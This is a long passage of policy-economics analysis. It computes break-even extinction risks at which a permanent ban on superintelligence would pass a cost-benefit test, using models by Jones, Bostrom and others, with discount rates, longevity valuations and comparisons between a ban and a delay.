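There may be a good explanation, because HHS's assumption gives strange results when incomes rise enormously. If a year of life were always worth six years' consumption, however rich people became, then in Jones's first model a 1% yearly risk of death would always be equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while growth would always add 10%. People would then do best to run the AI forever, even though it would almost certainly kill them eventually.

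All these models use one number for several different things. Growiec and Prettner point out that the curvature in their model determines both how willing people are to wait for consumption and how willing they are to gamble with extinction, and that nobody knows how closely the two are related. Many estimates of curvature come from evidence on savings or taxes, so they may be of little use for estimating how much risk of extinction people would accept.

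### Why richer and poorer people would answer differently

An extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer people have more to gain from growth. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, the break-even risk in Jones's second model is 4.9% for an American with average consumption. The same formula gives 10% for someone who consumes half as much and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much.

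EPA applies a single VSL to everyone, which hides this disagreement. A domestic appraisal also leaves out most of the people who would gain most from growth. Americans are much richer than most of the world. If extra income matters much less to people as they get richer, counting only Americans therefore gives a lower break-even risk than counting everyone. This assumes that people in poor countries would share in the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would bear the same risk of death for little in return.

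The formula is unreliable at very low incomes. With a curvature of 2, it implies that a year of life has no value to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. That is plainly false, because billions of people live on less and want to keep living. With logarithmic utility, this problem appears only below about $100 a year. Jones's broader point, that poorer people would accept more risk for the same rate of growth, is much more reliable than any particular figure for them.

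People also differ in their tolerance for risk, whatever their income. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner share this worry and add that competition may push company heads and political leaders to take risks that most people would reject. A cost-benefit analysis should use the preferences of everyone who would bear the risk, so it could favor a ban even when the people building AI think the gamble is worthwhile.

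### A permanent ban compared with waiting

In Jones's second model, the choice is between building AI now and never building it, but he notes that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Suppose the curvature is 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and AI built today would bring 10% growth and a 5% chance of extinction. A permanent ban is then slightly better than building AI now, because the break-even risk is 4.9%. But if ten years of safety research would lower the risk to 3%, doing the research first and then building AI is better than either.

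Waiting could do more than that if safety research is productive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that works only on safety at first, then follows its original development schedule from a later start. Using the AI Futures Project's judgments about the danger, Gan finds that a cautious version of this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption would not justify the remaining 8% risk, but with a curvature of 1.25, 10% growth would be enough to justify it.

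Freeman and Groom say that irreversible outcomes, such as extinction, are better suited to methods that put a value on keeping a choice open. Building a lethal AI would end all later choices, while a ban that a future government could lift would preserve them. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to wait, but not to rule out superintelligence forever.

The case for a permanent ban depends on how the break-even risk changes as people get richer without AI. In the example with a curvature of 2, ordinary growth of 2% a year lowers it from 4.9% today to 4.0% after ten years, 1.8% after fifty and 0.6% after a century, because people who are already rich gain less from faster growth. With logarithmic utility, it falls only from 36% to 31% over the century. If curvature is high, a ban could remain justified for a very long time even as AI became safer, as long as the risk did not fall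 faster than the break-even level. If curvature is close to the British figure, the growth from AI would by itself justify lifting the ban once the risk fell below about 30%.

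## Valuing longer lives and discounting them

A ban could also deprive people of years of life. In Jones's model, halving the yearly death rate was alone enough to justify a 25% risk of extinction. Bostrom considers a much larger gain, an end to aging, and calculates that it would justify a much higher risk.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom supposes that the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. On the day someone launches it, superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone. If it doesn't, everyone gets the longer life. Launching it raises life expectancy if

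(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. In his more modest scenario, where people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because everyone now alive will die eventually if nobody builds superintelligence. He does not offer the 97% figure as advice, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Most of his paper is about when to launch, but this first model compares launching now with never launching, which is the choice a permanent ban poses.

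### What the 97% assumes

The 40-year figure is life expectancy at birth, about 73 worldwide, minus the median age, a little over 30, rounded. It is probably slightly low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. Raising it to 50 years lowers the limit only to 96%.

The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At a constant rate of 0.07%, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). Bostrom calls this estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence could prevent some of those too.

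The point about accidents is fair, but the biology is much more demanding. Medicine would have to stop aging itself, because curing the diseases of old age one at a time achieves little. *The longevity dividend* (Grzesiak, Kern‐Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, since people would soon die of something else. A death rate of 0.07% also leaves almost no room for wars and pandemics. If a disaster had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the 1,400 years would shrink to about 580. Even then, the limit would be 93%.

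The 97% figure therefore changes little under most assumptions about how long people would live, as long as every year counts equally. Three other assumptions matter more. First, the model has only two outcomes, death for everyone or long life for everyone. It leaves out the possibility that superintelligence kills nobody but never cures aging, or cures it only for the rich. Second, the model assumes that longer lives begin the day superintelligence is launched. Third, it values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life now, which no government's rules would allow.

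### Applying official discount rates

Suppose a person has a constant yearly death rate m. Her chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and at a discount rate r, a year of life at that point counts for e^(−rt) of a year today. Adding up all her future years gives

1 ÷ (r + m)

discounted years. If m₀ is the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, building it is better when

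(1 − x) ÷ (r + m₁) > 1 ÷ (r + m₀)

and the break-even risk is therefore

1 − (r + m₁) ÷ (r + m₀)

Bostrom's figures give m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. At a 3% discount rate, a person has 1 ÷ 0.055 = 18.2 discounted years ahead without superintelligence and 1 ÷ 0.0307 = 32.6 with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6, or 44%.

The table gives examples for several discount rates. In the fourth column, the risk comes immediately, but death rates stay at 2.5% for another 20 years before they fall. In the last column, everyone lives exactly 40 more years without superintelligence and exactly 60 with it.

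| Discount rate | Where the rate comes from | 1,400 years, starting at once | 1,400 years, after a 20-year wait | 60 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Bostrom's first model | 97% | 95% | 33% |
| 0.5% | UK allowance for impatience alone | 81% | 70% | 30% |
| 1.5% | UK, health and life | 61% | 41% | 24% |
| 2% | US 2023 Circular (revoked) | 54% | 32% | 21% |
| 3% | US 2003 Circular, lower rate | 44% | 21% | 16% |
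| 7% | US 2003 Circular, higher rate | 26% | 5% | 5% |

Bostrom's own discounted results fit the third column. He tests seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%. In his tables for a world where AI never gets safer, a 1.5% discount rate makes launching at once better than never launching if the risk is 50%, but not if it is 80%. With a 3% or 5% rate, launching at once is better if the risk is 20%, but not if it is 50%.

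The limit falls so far because discounting removes most of the value of the 1,400 years. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today, and a year of life two centuries from now counts for about a quarter of 1%. Complete immortality would raise the break-even risk only from 44% to 45%, and a life expectancy of 200 years would be enough to bring it to 36%. Analysts who use American discount rates therefore don't need to settle whether anyone could live for a thousand years.

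The falling rates in the revoked 2023 Circular would restore only a little of the weight that discounting removes. Even if the discount rate dropped from 2% to 1.1% all at once in 2080 and stayed there, the break-even risk would rise only from 54% to about 62%.

American agencies can value lives per death prevented or per year gained. The 2003 Circular asks them to consider reporting both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. With constant death rates, the two methods give the same break-even risk. If an analyst values each death that superintelligence would prevent at a fixed VSL, the yearly saving per person is (m₀ − m₁) × VSL. The present value of these savings is (m₀ − m₁) × VSL ÷ (r + m₁). Setting (1 − x) times that amount equal to the expected loss, x × VSL, gives the same formula as before.

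### Death rates that rise with age

Assuming a constant death rate keeps the mathematics simple but is unrealistic. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths worldwide each year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people's deaths are decades away, so discounting shrinks the benefit of preventing them by more than the formula implies.

HHS's typical 40-year-old has 40.7 years left to live, or 23.1 when discounted at 3%, compared with 18.2 in the formula. She has more to lose and less to gain, so her break-even risk is roughly 30% instead of 44%. At a 7% discount rate, it is about 5% instead of 26%.

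A population contains people of all ages, though, and some will die soon. If remaining lifespans were spread evenly between zero and 80 years, the average would still be 40, and the break-even risk would be 36% at a 3% discount rate and 17% at 7%. If the gains start at once, these figures are more realistic than 44% and 26%. With a 20-year wait, the evenly spread population has a break-even risk of 23% at 3% and 5% at 7%, almost the same as in the table.

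### When the gains and the deaths would come

The wait is worth taking seriously, partly because Bostrom doubts, elsewhere in his paper, that AI systems just short of full capability would reduce death rates quickly. His reason is that many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence would speed up the discovery of treatments, and perhaps their manufacture, but testing whether a drug slows aging would still require waiting for people to age.

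Researchers may find a way around part of this problem. The review *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* suggests giving middle-aged adults a candidate drug for a year and checking whether their blood chemistry changes as it does in mice whose lives a drug has extended. A positive result would justify a longer trial but would not show that the drug makes people live longer, so a gap of some years between launch and the main gains seems likely.

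If the gains came before the danger, the break-even risk would rise instead. With constant death rates and a 3% discount rate, it would be 82% if death rates fell at once and the chance of extinction came 20 years later. At 7%, superintelligence would pass the test even if extinction in 20 years were certain, which is a good reason not to combine that rate with constant death rates. An analyst who expects superintelligence to behave well at first and become dangerous later should state the expected gap, because it can matter more than the length of the extra life.

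### Whether to discount life-years like money

John Graham, who headed the White House office that produced the 2003 Circular, explains in *Valuing the Future* (2007) that the 7% discount rate is meant for rules whose costs displace investment, and the 3% rate for rules whose costs fall on consumers. A year of life is not capital that someone could invest at 7%, so the 3% rate is more relevant to the life-years that a ban might save or give up.

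A well-known argument supports discounting lives at the same rate as money. Suppose $10 million saves one life today. Invested at 3%, it becomes about $20 million after 24 years and could save two. An analyst who discounted the money but not the lives would always prefer to wait, and so would never save anyone. Graham cites the economists Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin, who showed in 1983 that using a lower rate for benefits than for costs leads to "peculiar, even absurd, consequences."

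That argument applies when people can exchange money for lives at different dates. Bostrom compares years of life with other years of life, so an analyst can avoid the absurdity by discounting them all at the same rate, whether 3% or zero.

Graham also draws on a distinction by the economist Geoffrey Heal. For a small project in a large economy, analysts should discount consumption, at perhaps 3%. For a policy that changes the path of the whole economy, they should model that economy and discount well-being, possibly at zero. Graham thought the first approach would almost always suit American regulations, because a single regulation rarely has a noticeable effect on national growth. A ban on superintelligence would be an exception if the technology could do even a fraction of what its supporters expect, so Graham's reasoning supports a rate below 3% here.

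The British rate of 1.5% for health is closer to what Heal describes. If an analyst removed the rate's whole allowance for catastrophe, to avoid counting extinction twice, the rate would fall to 0.5% and the break-even risk would rise from 61% to 81%. Removing all of it probably goes too far, because wars and other disasters could still cut short the gains.

A VSL that rises with income has a similar effect to a lower discount rate. If the value of a life-year grows by 1.117% a year, as HHS assumes for the VSL, a 3% discount rate reduces the value of future life-years by only about 1.9% a year. The break-even risk then rises from 44% to 55%, or from 26% to 29% with a 7% discount rate. The adjusted American rate of 1.9% is close to the British 1.5%. An analyst should not apply the growing VSL to the British rate as well, because that rate already allows for rising incomes.

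This adjustment works only when incomes grow at ordinary rates. If superintelligence made incomes grow by 10% a year, the dollar value of a life-year would grow faster than any official discount rate, so an analyst should count years of life directly.

Discount rates also change the dollar value of more ordinary gains. Twenty extra years of life are worth $12.2 million at HHS's value of $611,000 per year. If those years begin 40 years from now, a 3% discount rate reduces them to the equivalent of 4.5 years, worth $2.8 million. A 7% rate reduces them to about eight months, worth roughly $670,000 even at HHS's higher value of $1,030,000 per life-year.

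### If the extra years are better

Superintelligence might improve life as well as lengthen it. Bostrom gives each year a quality weight, q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it, and with discounting the break-even risk becomes

1 − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (r + m₁) ÷ (r + m₀)

If life became twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 44% to 72% at a 3% discount rate, and from 26% to 63% at 7%. This agrees with Bostrom's results for a doubled quality of life and a 3% rate, in which launching is better than never launching at a 50% risk but not at 80%. No discount rate could bring the break-even risk below 50% in this case, because people's quality of life would double immediately.

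A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on whether superintelligence improves life as well as lengthening it. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. If superintelligence only lengthens life, the best delay in Bostrom's model grows from 10.4 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 12.5 years at 5%. Most of the reward is centuries away, so an impatient person cares more about surviving the next few decades. If superintelligence also doubles the quality of life, the same rise in the discount rate shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7, because part of the reward starts at launch and an impatient person wants it soon.

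The reversal applies only to waiting. When the choice is between building now and never building, a higher discount rate always lowers the break-even risk, whatever the quality of life.

Money alone probably wouldn't make life twice as good. In Jones's model, with a curvature of 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, even infinite wealth makes a year only one-sixth better. With logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to double the value of a year. A doubling would have to come mainly from better health, relationships or abilities. An analyst who has already counted higher incomes as a benefit of superintelligence must leave them out of the quality weight.

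### If extra years are worth less and less

Bostrom doubts that people would really treat 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Few people, he points out, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He allows for this with a curvature for years of life, like the one for money. If L is a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ is the curvature, the value of her life is proportional to

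L^(1 − γ)

He takes 0.26 as a typical value of γ from health-economics research, with 0.15 as a low value and 0.35 as a high one. For equal quality and a 3% discount rate, the typical value gives a break-even risk of 1 − (18.2 ÷ 32.6)^0.74, or 35%, compared with 44% when every discounted year counts the same. The high value gives 32%. Without discounting, the typical value only reduces Bostrom's 97% to 93%.

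These curvatures are surprisingly low. At 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her discounted years. That is only a little more cautious than accepting the coin flip that Bostrom says most people would refuse. The estimates also come from research on ordinary lifespans, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value a ninth century of life.

The opposite problem is that Bostrom may count some impatience twice. People in surveys may value distant years less partly because they are impatient, and Bostrom discounts the years before applying the curvature. A careful appraisal would show the result with discounting alone, with curvature alone and with both. Bostrom's tables let readers make part of this comparison.

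Some people hold a stricter view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the case for building superintelligence has to depend mainly on better years, higher incomes or fewer early deaths.

Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive today because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, all of which he assumes superintelligence would relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value their time, even in poor conditions. It can't show how they would feel about several more centuries, but at official discount rates those centuries have little effect on the result.

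### Published estimates of slower aging

The closest thing to a conventional appraisal of longer life is an estimate of what Americans would pay for slower aging. In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) modeled people who choose how much to work, spend and rest over their lives. They set the average VSL at $11.5 million for adults between 25 and 65, and calculated how much it would rise if people lived longer or stayed healthier.

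They considered several cases named after fictional characters. The Struldbruggs of *Gulliver's Travels* live longer, but their health keeps declining. Dorian Gray stays healthy but dies at the usual age. Peter Pan stands for slower aging, which improves both health and survival. The following values are for a 40-year-old.

| Change | Value of the first extra year |
|---|---|
| One more year of life, with health declining as now | $199,000 to $232,000 |
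| One more year of good health, with no longer life | $430,000 to $473,000 |
| One more year of life through slower aging | $334,000 |

In this model, better health is worth more than extra time. An appraisal that counted only additional years would therefore miss much of the potential benefit of superintelligence. It could also overstate the value of extra decades that people would not much enjoy because their health was poor.

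Each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, because it comes later and is discounted more. For a 40-year-old, the value of an extra year gained through slower aging falls from $334,000 for the first to $286,000 for the tenth, $236,000 for the twentieth and $190,000 for the thirtieth. Better health slows this decline by making the later years more valuable.

These figures allow a rough check on the 60-year scenario. Scott and colleagues' 40-year-old has 39.5 years left, almost the same as Bostrom's average person. Using estimates for the years they don't report, the first 20 extra years are worth about $5.7 million, which raises the value of her remaining life from $11.5 million to $17.2 million. The break-even risk is 1 − 11.5 ÷ 17.2, or 33%. If her health declined as it does now, the 20 years would be worth only about $3 million and the break-even risk would be 21%. Both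 risks are above the 16% in the table of worked examples, but far below 97%.

The national totals justify a lower risk than the 21% that the same method gives for the 40-year-old gaining ten years. Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in aging that adds one year to American life expectancy at $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people alive in 2017 and the rest to people not yet born. They value a slowdown that adds ten years at $367 trillion. At $11.5 million each, the lives of 325 million Americans are worth $3.7 quadrillion, so a ten-year gain would justify a risk of about 9%, or less if only living people counted. The gap probably arises in part because a slowdown that adds ten years to a newborn's life adds fewer to the life of someone already old.

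*International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later paper by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, extends the estimate to other countries and puts the yearly benefit of one more year of life expectancy at 4% to 5% of GDP. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. If that benefit continued forever, it would be worth $40 trillion to $50 trillion at a 3% discount rate, close to the earlier figure.

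The review of anti-aging drugs cites a much lower estimate, from a study that valued a 20% reduction in how fast death rates rise with age at $7.1 trillion over 50 years, in 2010 dollars. The review describes the published estimates as differing 270-fold, but that seems to rest on a misreading of the larger ones. The $367 trillion is for a ten-year gain in life expectancy, not for ten years of benefits. It is about 52 times the $7.1 trillion, while the estimate for a one-year gain is about five times the $7.1 trillion. That is still a big difference, so an analyst should not treat either figure as the established value of slower aging.

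### Evidence for benefits nobody has produced

All these values depend on the assumption that the treatment exists. Grzesiak and colleagues, several of whom work for a longevity company, are enthusiastic about drugs that would act on many diseases of aging at once, but they acknowledge that such drugs "remain largely unrealised clinically."

Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, is a familiar candidate for lengthening life, but it is far from proven. Scott and colleagues used a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, whose average age was 75. After five years, those taking metformin appeared to have 68% less cancer and 67% less cardiovascular disease than they would have had without it. If the drug worked that well for everyone, starting it at 75 would add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth.

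Analysts should be suspicious of effects that large from a single pill. Men who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their health, and results for older men with diabetes may not apply to women or healthy people. Scott and colleagues say that a large trial still has to confirm the benefit. Their estimate is easy to adjust. If the drug is a tenth as effective in people without diabetes, it has a tenth of the value.

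A drug regulator would not approve metformin for aging without such a trial, but a cost-benefit analysis can include a benefit without proof that it will occur. Under the 2003 Circular, analysts should formally analyze uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects exceed $1 billion, as those of a ban on superintelligence easily would. They should therefore assign a probability to longer life, as they would to extinction. Requiring clinical trials for the gains but accepting expert surveys for the danger would bias the analysis toward the ban, and doing the opposite would bias it toward superintelligence.

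Suppose there is a probability c that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone goes on to end aging, and that otherwise death rates stay the same. The break-even risk is then

1 − L₀ ÷ (c × L₁ + (1 − c) × L₀)

where L₀ and L₁ are the discounted years a person has without and with the treatment. Using 18.2 and 32.6 years, the values at a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance of success lowers the break-even risk from 44% to 28%, and a 10% chance lowers it to 7%. If the gains also take 20 years to arrive, the figures are about 12% and 3%. Without discounting, a 10% chance would still justify a 77% risk, because a small chance of 1,400 years outweighs almost everything else.

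The analyst also needs to estimate the chance that people would find the treatment without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialized AI or ordinary medical research might produce a breakthrough against aging, and a narrowly written ban would leave both legal. If the chance of ending aging were 50% with superintelligence and 30% without it, and the gains started at the same time either way, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would be about 11%.

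## Reaching a verdict and testing it

Estimates of the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone range from under 1% to near certainty, but an analyst still has to recommend something. Analysts usually ask whether anyone has good reason to think the probability is above the break-even risk.

### Break-even analysis in official guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends break-even analysis for effects that are hard to quantify. In its example, a water-quality rule costs $105 million a year, and nobody has put a dollar value on the cleaner rivers. The rule passes only if the cleaner rivers are worth at least that much, and officials have to judge whether they are.

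British officials call the same figure a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells analysts to calculate switching values for at least the option they prefer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* works through an imaginary project with benefits of £3.54 million, running costs of £958,000 and an expected initial investment of £2 million. The project stops being worthwhile if the initial investment reaches £2.582 million, an overrun of 29%. Officials can look up how often similar projects overrun by that much, but they have no such record for superintelligence.

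The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks cost-benefit analysis can still work if analysts can at least put limits on the unknown. Suppose a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that banning it would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall. If the range included benefits below $500 million, the analyst would need to know more to reach a verdict.

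Both situations arise in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. Leaving aside the end of civilization, the benefits outweigh the harm unless the new dangers raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15%. Clancy took forecasts from the same tournament of superforecasters and experts that produced the 0.38% and 3% estimates for AI. The experts' forecasts of yearly deaths were 20 times higher than the superforecasters' but still well below that threshold, so the disagreement didn't change the answer. For extinction, the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 140, and the answer could depend on which group was right. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters.

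### When a permanent ban passes

The table below compares four versions of the gains from superintelligence with four estimates of the risk. It assumes that the ban works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce, and that the only alternative is to build superintelligence at once. The longevity figures come from the previous section. The growth figures come from Jones's formula, using the same discount rates and 2.5% yearly death rate, along with 10% growth, a curvature of 1.25 and a year of life worth 6 to 11 years' consumption.

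| Gains from superintelligence | Break-even risk at 1.5%, 3% and 7% | Does a ban pass if the risk is 0.38%? | 5%? | 10%? | 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 9–15%, 7–13%, 5–9% | No | No | Depends | Yes |
| 20 more years of life | 24%, 16%, 5% | No | Only just, at 7% | Only at 7% | Yes |
| An end to aging, at once | 61%, 44%, 26% | No | No | No | Yes |
| An end to aging, 20 years later | 41%, 21%, 5% | No | Only just, at 7% | Only at 7% | Yes |

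The 0.38% is the median superforecaster's estimate, 5% and 10% are the medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 75% is the chance of catastrophe Gan calculated from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the growth row, a 10% risk justifies a ban at a 7% discount rate. At the lower rates, it justifies a ban only if a year of life is worth closer to 11 years of consumption than to 6.

Someone who puts the risk between 0.38% and 10%, and expects superintelligence to end aging at once, can reject the permanent ban without settling on a number. Someone whose range is 5% to 75% can't reach a verdict in any row of the table. Averaging the four estimates with equal weight gives 23%, but more than four-fifths of that comes from the 75% estimate. At a 3% discount rate, 23% is just enough to justify a ban if superintelligence takes 20 years to end aging, so the verdict in that case depends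 almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives the most worried forecasters.

At 3%, adding 10% growth to an immediate end to aging raises the break-even risk from 44% to between 50% and 55%. But every row is calculated as if its gains were certain. With only a one-in-ten chance of ending aging and no other gains, a 10% risk is enough for the ban to pass the cost-benefit test.

### Comparing the ban with a delay

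A ban that beats one alternative may still lose to another. HM Treasury illustrates this with an imaginary pollution problem. Banning the pollutant entirely has a net value of £45 million, compared with £25 million for leaving things as they are, so the ban would win if those were the only choices. But expanding the existing clean-up team removes 95% of the pollution and has a net value of £55 million, and the Treasury recommends that option.

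The obvious alternative to a permanent ban on superintelligence is a temporary delay. Suppose the risk is 50% today and ten years of safety research would cut it to 20%. At a 3% discount rate, a person has 18.2 discounted years of life left without superintelligence and 32.6 if it arrives safely and ends aging.

- Building at once gives her half of 32.6, or 16.3 years.
- A permanent ban gives her 18.2 years.
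- A ten-year delay gives her 22.7 years.

The delay gives the average person 7.7 discounted years during the decade of waiting. The years after that count for only 0.58 of their full value, because of discounting and because she may die before then, so an 80% chance of 32.6 years adds another 15.0. The permanent ban is better than building at once, but it gives her 4.5 fewer discounted years than the delay.

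How long a delay lasts doesn't affect whether it beats a permanent ban. Life is the same under both policies until the delay ends, so only what happens afterward matters. Building at that point is better than continuing the ban if the risk has fallen below 44%. A longer delay only shrinks the difference from today's point of view, because fewer people live to see it.

Nobody knows in advance whether the research will work. HM Treasury recommends real options analysis, a method for valuing the ability to keep a choice open, but warns that its probabilities can give a false sense of accuracy. Suppose there is an even chance that ten years of research cuts the risk to 20%, and that otherwise the risk is 80%. Building regardless gives 17.1 discounted years per person, which is worse than a permanent ban. If the government can tell which case it is in, it can build only when the risk is 20% and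 otherwise keep the ban, which gives 20.5 years.

An official panel might not be able to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose it always recognizes a safe system but sometimes approves a dangerous one. In this example, it would have to approve about two-thirds of the dangerous systems before a permanent ban became the better policy. If safety research had only a one-in-ten chance of success, that threshold would fall to 7.5%. The best argument for a permanent ban is therefore that safety research will probably fail and officials may not notice. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks allowing superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that writing precise enough standards could be difficult.

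### How long to wait

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of his results at a 3% discount rate, assuming superintelligence lengthens life but doesn't otherwise improve it.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build at once | Build at once | Never build | Never build |
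| 0.1% | Build at once | Build at once | 142 years | 612 years |
| 1% | Build at once | Build at once | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Build at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, never building superintelligence is best only if the risk starts high and research does nothing to reduce it. Without discounting, even an 80% or 95% risk isn't high enough, and never building is best only in the case of a 99% risk with no progress.

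The case for a permanent ban is slightly stronger than it may seem, because it requires high risk and extremely slow progress, but not zero progress. A wait of 142 years would outlast everyone now alive, so on the present-people view it hardly differs from a permanent ban.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk has fallen to about 15%, whether it started at 50% or 99%. At that point, another year of research would gain the average person about half a discounted year of life through greater safety, but she would lose about as much because she might die before the launch and would wait longer for the benefits. Many people would find a 15% chance of killing everyone an outrageous risk to take on purpose. Launching at that risk is still best in the model because the model, like Jones's, gives no extra weight to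 humanity's survival.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk is between 3.6 months and 4.1 years. This advice works only if developers can test a possibly lethal system without losing control of it. It also depends on competitors. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it would lose its lead if it paused alone for a year or more.

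Better medicine would mean fewer deaths during a pause, which would justify a longer one. In one scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years for a 50% risk and 6.3 years for an 80% risk. If death rates fell to the level expected from superintelligence before anyone deployed it, those pauses would lengthen to 6.3 and 18 years. With a lower discount rate as well, they would lengthen to 14.9 and 33.8 years. If a ban left medical AI legal, continuing the ban could therefore become easier to justify.

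### How a pause or ban could go wrong

These results assume that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects with less public oversight. Countries might cheat on a treaty or go to war over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, which would make progress dangerously abrupt once it ended. Enforcing the pause could make governments more totalitarian. A pause that politicians promised would be temporary might never end.

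Most of these problems also apply to a permanent ban, and those that come from enforcement would last longer. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and he acknowledges that campaigning for a pause could also do good, for instance by increasing funding for safety work. An analyst therefore can't subtract these problems from the benefits of a ban. The possibility of secret or foreign projects is easier to quantify.

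Let 1.00 be the value of the average person's life without superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate, an end to aging is worth 32.6 ÷ 18.2, or 1.79. Building openly with a 50% risk is worth half of that, or 0.90, so a ban that never fails is better. Now suppose the ban has a 30% chance of failing straight away, and that whoever builds superintelligence illegally is more careless and runs a 70% risk. The ban is then worth

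(0.7 × 1.00) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 1.79) = 0.86

which is less than the 0.90 from building openly. With risks of 50% and 70%, the ban has to have less than a 23% chance of failing to be worthwhile.

The extra danger of illegal projects causes the reversal. If they carried the same 50% risk as legal ones, the ban would be worth 0.97. A ban that sometimes fails would then be a mixture of a working ban and no ban, so its value would lie between the two, and failure couldn't make it worse than building openly. The common objection that "someone will build it anyway" is therefore incomplete without a reason to think illegal projects would be more dangerous than legal ones.

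One such reason, from Bostrom, is that development could shift to the least scrupulous developers and the least cooperative states. But illegal projects might have fewer chips and have to work more slowly. The timing of a failure matters too. If the ban in the example had a 30% chance of failing after 20 years instead of immediately, it would be worth 0.95 even with the 70% risk, because everyone would first get two more decades of ordinary life.

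### Old and young, rich and poor

An average person with 40 years left doesn't represent everyone. The next table keeps the ten-year delay but compares a person who would otherwise live exactly 10 more years with one who would live exactly 60. The figures are in years, discounted at 3%.

| Policy | 10 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once, 50% risk | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Wait ten years, then build with a 20% risk | 8.6 | 27.9 |
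| Permanent ban | 8.6 | 27.8 |

The older person does best by far if superintelligence is built at once, because she won't live to benefit from the delay. The younger person loses heavily from building at once and has almost no reason to prefer the delay to a permanent ban. The break-even risk is 73% for the older person and 15% for the younger. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake and they might want to hurry for hers.

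Many people believe that policy should give extra weight to those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are also the least able to wait. He finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

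The answer changes if being badly off means having had few years of life so far. A 20-year-old then has a stronger claim than an 80-year-old, which favors delay. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years. The example is convincing for two people who would die at the same age, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that a person facing death at 20 is worse off than one facing death at 80.

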